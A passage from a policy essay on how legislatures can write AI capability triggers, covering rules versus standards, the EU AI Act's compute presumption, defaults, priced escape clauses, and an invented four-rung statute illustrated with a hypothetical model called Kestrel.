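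The law can also limit officials' discretion by fixing who decides, by what date, on what evidence, and what happens if nobody decides. If a judge must rule within 20 days, using test reports that both sides have seen, "dangerous" is still as vague as before, but a minister will find it much harder to use the word to punish a company for criticizing the government.

### What survives of the argument

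The sceptic can answer that only the four doubtful models matter. Hart nearly concedes this about a law that requires a company to charge a "fair rate". Some rates are plainly too high or too low, but regulators are unlikely to encounter them, and the real cases lie in between. Hart also thought that plain cases are plain because they are familiar and keep recurring. The most capable model in the world is new almost by definition, so there is no history of similar cases to consult.

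This is a serious problem, though not every model falls in the range where it is unclear whether it has a dangerous capability. In hacking, GPT-6 Astra seems to have skipped that range. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both had to act on models when they could say only that they could not rule out a dangerous capability. A state should therefore expect one of the first cases under its trigger, perhaps the very first, to be doubtful. In such a case, the limits on procedure matter more than the trigger's wording.

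Another answer is that a state determined to act can reinterpret the words. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied to Hart with a case that, as Schauer recounts, seemed to fall within the clear core of the ban on vehicles in the park. Some patriots want to mount a military truck on a pedestal there as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it seems odd to apply the ban to a monument. Fuller concluded that a rule's language can never determine the result by itself. If a rule's purpose can exclude a truck that its words cover, it can also bring in things that its words don't cover, and "national security" is a purpose that can be read very broadly. The appeal court's reading of "supply chain risk" in the Anthropic case shows how broadly a fairly detailed definition can be read.

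Officials find it harder to reinterpret a trigger when they have to do it in public. A minister who declared that a model could reliably break into hardened networks, after it had failed every test run, would have to explain those failures to a judge. This protection disappears if the scores are secret, the judge defers to the minister, or another statute allows the same step without a trigger. In any of those cases, the argument that rules collapse back into discretion is mostly right. Otherwise, it shows only that some discretion will remain.

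### A number that selects and a judgement that decides

The simplest mixed design uses a compute threshold to choose which models to test and a standard to decide what to do about the results. Under this design, nobody tests a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Transformer suggests also covering models whose abilities match those of models above the line, and admits that this is "a bit of a fudge". Officials would need to know roughly what a model can do before deciding whether to test it.

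Compute can also serve as evidence within a standard. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, courts could treat a model's training compute as one indication that its developer should have foreseen a harm, even if no statute sets a threshold. A judge could then give the number less weight as it becomes outdated, but a developer could not know in advance how much weight it would get.

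A legislature can instead enact a standard and have an agency turn it into rules before anyone faces a penalty. Hart describes laws of this kind that require "safe systems" of work. The agency holds something like a judicial inquiry into an industry, then specifies what counts as safe there. The growth bounds in the SAFE AI Act would work similarly. If the agency never writes the rules, companies are left with the vague standard or with no enforceable duty.

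### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act combines these methods. It puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their abilities could cause harm on a scale that matters to the whole EU. The European Commission's online edition of the act sets out the conditions in *Article 51* and the procedure in *Article 52*:

- A model belongs in the class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the European Commission's *Recital 111* explains as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models.
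- The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.
- The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. It may argue that, exceptionally, the model presents no systemic risk.
- The Commission may designate other models, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.
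- The Commission can amend the thresholds and add benchmarks.

The presumption determines who bears the burden of proof. The developer of a mediocre model trained with 1.3×10^25 operations has to produce evidence that the model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that the duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the developer's argument, and that safeguards do not rebut the presumption, because they reduce a capable model's risk without making it less capable. No presumption applies to an excellent model trained with 6×10^24 operations, so the Commission has to make the case for designating it.

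That case rests on Annex XIII, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. It lists seven criteria: parameters, the quality or size of the training data, compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results, market reach and number of users. The annex sets no weights for them and no minimum number that a model must meet. It does contain a small rule, under which a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. For the rest, the Commission makes an "overall assessment".

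The Commission faces some procedural limits. It must publish a list of the models in the class, so outsiders can compare its treatment of similar ones, which they cannot do with the NSA's secret threshold. A developer can ask it to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new reasons. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the developer can see the file and reply in writing. The rules granting these two rights took effect on August 10, 2026, and the Future of Life Institute summarizes them in *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

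These limits prevent overreach better than they prevent inaction. The Commission "may" designate a model, so it breaks no rule by leaving an obviously capable one alone. It "shall" update the thresholds, but only "when necessary", and it decides when that is. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were about to cross the threshold. Since the guidelines treat "most advanced" as a level that rises over time, more and more of those models will have a reasonable claim to an exception, and the Commission will have to judge each claim.

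Clarifying the vague standard also seems to be a low priority. An internal document from February added a review of the compute threshold to the year's priorities and removed the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Researchers have proposed making the standard more exact with a statistical method that condenses many benchmark results into a few measures of general capability. The method is described in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission's research center published. The Commission could then set a cut-off on those measures, but it would still have to choose the benchmarks, and developers would train for them.

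Classification is a fairly mild consequence. The developer has to assess and reduce risks and protect the model from theft. Since August 2 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the presumption at 10^25 operations only brings a model under supervision, and the Commission needs further grounds to restrict it or take it off the market.

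### Defaults and public reasons

A presumption concerns a fact, whereas a default determines what happens if officials do nothing. A statute could provide that a block on release begins 14 days after a model passes a hacking test, unless the Commerce Secretary publishes reasons for allowing the release. The bank-closure law uses a similar device. If officials would otherwise fail to decide three cases in ten, the default applies in those three. It also makes leniency visible, because the Secretary must publicly justify it.

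The weakness is that a carelessly drafted statute would allow an empty reason, such as "Release is in the national interest." A better statute would require the Secretary to state the model's score, explain why the model is safe enough despite that score, and set a date for reviewing the decision. Some of the reasons may have to stay classified, in which case a congressional committee could read the full version.

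Whether a measure starts or ends by default should depend on how much harm it could do. Testing can start automatically because an unnecessary test does little harm. A takeover should end automatically, say after 90 days, because officials who run a valuable company may find reasons to keep it.

### Escape clauses with a price

A trigger with no exceptions will sometimes require a government to do something terrible, and everyone knows the government will then look for a way out. An escape clause provides one in advance and attaches a penalty to using it. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) models this for central banks. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but can overrule the banker if it accepts a fixed penalty. The penalty is enough to deter the government from overruling after a small economic shock. It would not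 be enough after a large one, so the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled.

Suppose overriding an AI trigger carries a political penalty of 10, in arbitrary units. A government will not override it for a gain of 3, such as pleasing a donor, but will for a gain of 15, such as stopping an attack that no test covers. The penalty might come from requiring a vote in Congress, a public statement by the president or compensation for the developer. Under this model, governments would seldom use an override clause with a well-set penalty, because a developer that expects an override has reason to make concessions first. A lack of overrides would therefore not show that the clause had no effect.

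It is hard to decide what an override should require. Compensation comes from taxpayers, so it may not deter the official who makes the decision. A public statement is a weak deterrent if the company is unpopular, and no deterrent if the override is secret. But if an override requires a two-thirds vote of both houses, the government may be unable to win that vote in the week when it needs to act.

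### Counting indicators

A trigger could require a model to meet a set number of indicators, such as three out of five. Suppose each of five tests flags a dangerous model 80 percent of the time and a harmless one 20 percent of the time, and that the errors are independent. Requiring three flags would catch 94 percent of dangerous models and only 6 percent of harmless ones. Requiring just one would catch 67 percent of harmless models, and requiring all five would miss 67 percent of dangerous ones.

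Counting works well when the tests measure the same danger in different ways, although the gain would be smaller in practice because real errors overlap. It works badly when each test measures a different danger. A model that could help make a biological weapon but was otherwise harmless would trip the biology test 80 percent of the time and each of the other four 20 percent of the time. It would get at least three flags only about 15 percent of the time. For separate dangers, one clear result should be enough.

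### Which rungs need the precision

The usual advice is to write rules for the lower capability triggers, because many models reach them, and standards for the higher ones, because few do. This follows from Kaplow's account of the costs of rules and standards.

The case for the reverse is that vague conditions do the most damage where officials are most tempted to abuse them. Officials gain little by wrongly demanding a report but might gain a great deal by wrongly taking control of a company. A loose duty to disclose "significant" new abilities could be acceptable for reporting, because the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork.

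A legislature can meet both concerns by requiring a precise test as well as a judgement. Before a takeover, the model would have to pass a named test, and a judge would have to find that the danger required the takeover. Officials could not act on suspicion alone, and the judge could spare a developer whose model passed but poses little danger. This combination favors restraint, so someone who mainly fears a hesitant government would want the test result to be sufficient, with the takeover going ahead unless officials object.

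### One model on a four-rung ladder

An invented statute shows how these parts fit together. It has four rungs.

| Rung | Written trigger | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The developer expects a model's training to exceed 10^25 operations, counting any synthetic data in full | The duty applies anyway |
| Testing | A reported model scores within 10 points of the best model on sale on a published index, or the agency designates it with published reasons | Testing starts after 14 days |
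| Blocking release | At least 50 successes in 100 runs against a hardened network whose design is secret | The block starts at once and continues |
| Operational control | The developer of a blocked model has missed a 30-day deadline for 12 listed security measures, and a judge finds a danger of mass deaths that milder steps would not adequately reduce | No takeover begins, and an existing one ends after 90 days or when all 12 measures are in place |

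A developer plans a model called Kestrel, with 10^11 parameters and 1.2×10^13 training tokens. Pre-training will take 6 × 10^11 × 1.2×10^13 = 7.2×10^24 operations, and reinforcement learning another 2×10^24. The developer will also use 1.2×10^24 to generate synthetic data for Kestrel and a second model. If it could count only half of that towards Kestrel, the total would be 9.8×10^24, just under the reporting threshold. The statute counts all of it, so the total is 1.04×10^25 and the developer must report. Someone may still have to judge what the developer expected, but the compute plan that the developer files before training limits that judgement, and an auditor can compare the plan with the developer's cloud invoices.

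Kestrel scores 146 on the index, and the best model on sale scores 152. Someone has to judge whether the developer's testing showed the best Kestrel can do, since a poor score would have spared the model the government's tests. A published protocol fixes the tools and the budget, and the agency can repeat the test. If Kestrel had scored 141, the agency could still have designated it, but would have had to explain why in public.

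**Blocking release.** Kestrel breaks into the network in 57 of 100 runs, but a setup fault turns out to have exposed a password in 20 of the runs, 12 of which succeeded. Officials want to keep the score of 57. The developer's lawyers want to count the 12 as failures, which would lower the score to 45. The testing protocol, written the year before, requires testers to repair the fault and repeat all 20 runs. Kestrel succeeds in 10 of them, for a final score of 55, and the block begins. The testers had to judge which runs the fault affected, but they did so from the logs before repeating any runs, and an outside reviewer checked their list.

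The Secretary now wants to lift the block because a foreign company is about to release something similar. The statute allows this if the Secretary publishes the score and the reasons. The Secretary therefore has wide discretion, limited mainly by the risk of public embarrassment if the decision is wrong.

**Operational control.** With Kestrel off the market, the main danger is that someone steals it. After 30 days, inspectors find 11 of the 12 security measures in place. They have to judge whether each one works, using a checklist the developer has had from the start. The government's analysts put the chance that a theft leads to an attack killing 1,000 people within the next year at 2 percent. The developer puts it at 0.1 percent, and a court-appointed expert at 0.5 percent. Those estimates imply 20, 1 and 5 expected deaths, and no measurement can settle which is right.

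The judge must decide whether the danger is great enough, and whether an order to disconnect Kestrel's servers would reduce it enough. Two careful judges could disagree, so the judge does have the discretion that the collapse argument predicts. But neither could approve a takeover if Kestrel had failed the network test or the developer had met its deadline. The developer can also end a takeover by installing the twelfth measure.

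Under these limits, officials could not have taken control if the developer had installed all 12 measures on day 29, even if the danger was still as high as the government's analysts believed. A legislature that finds this intolerable could add an escape clause that requires a vote of Congress. Letting the Secretary waive the security deadline instead would defeat the purpose of the precondition, which is to restrain the Secretary.
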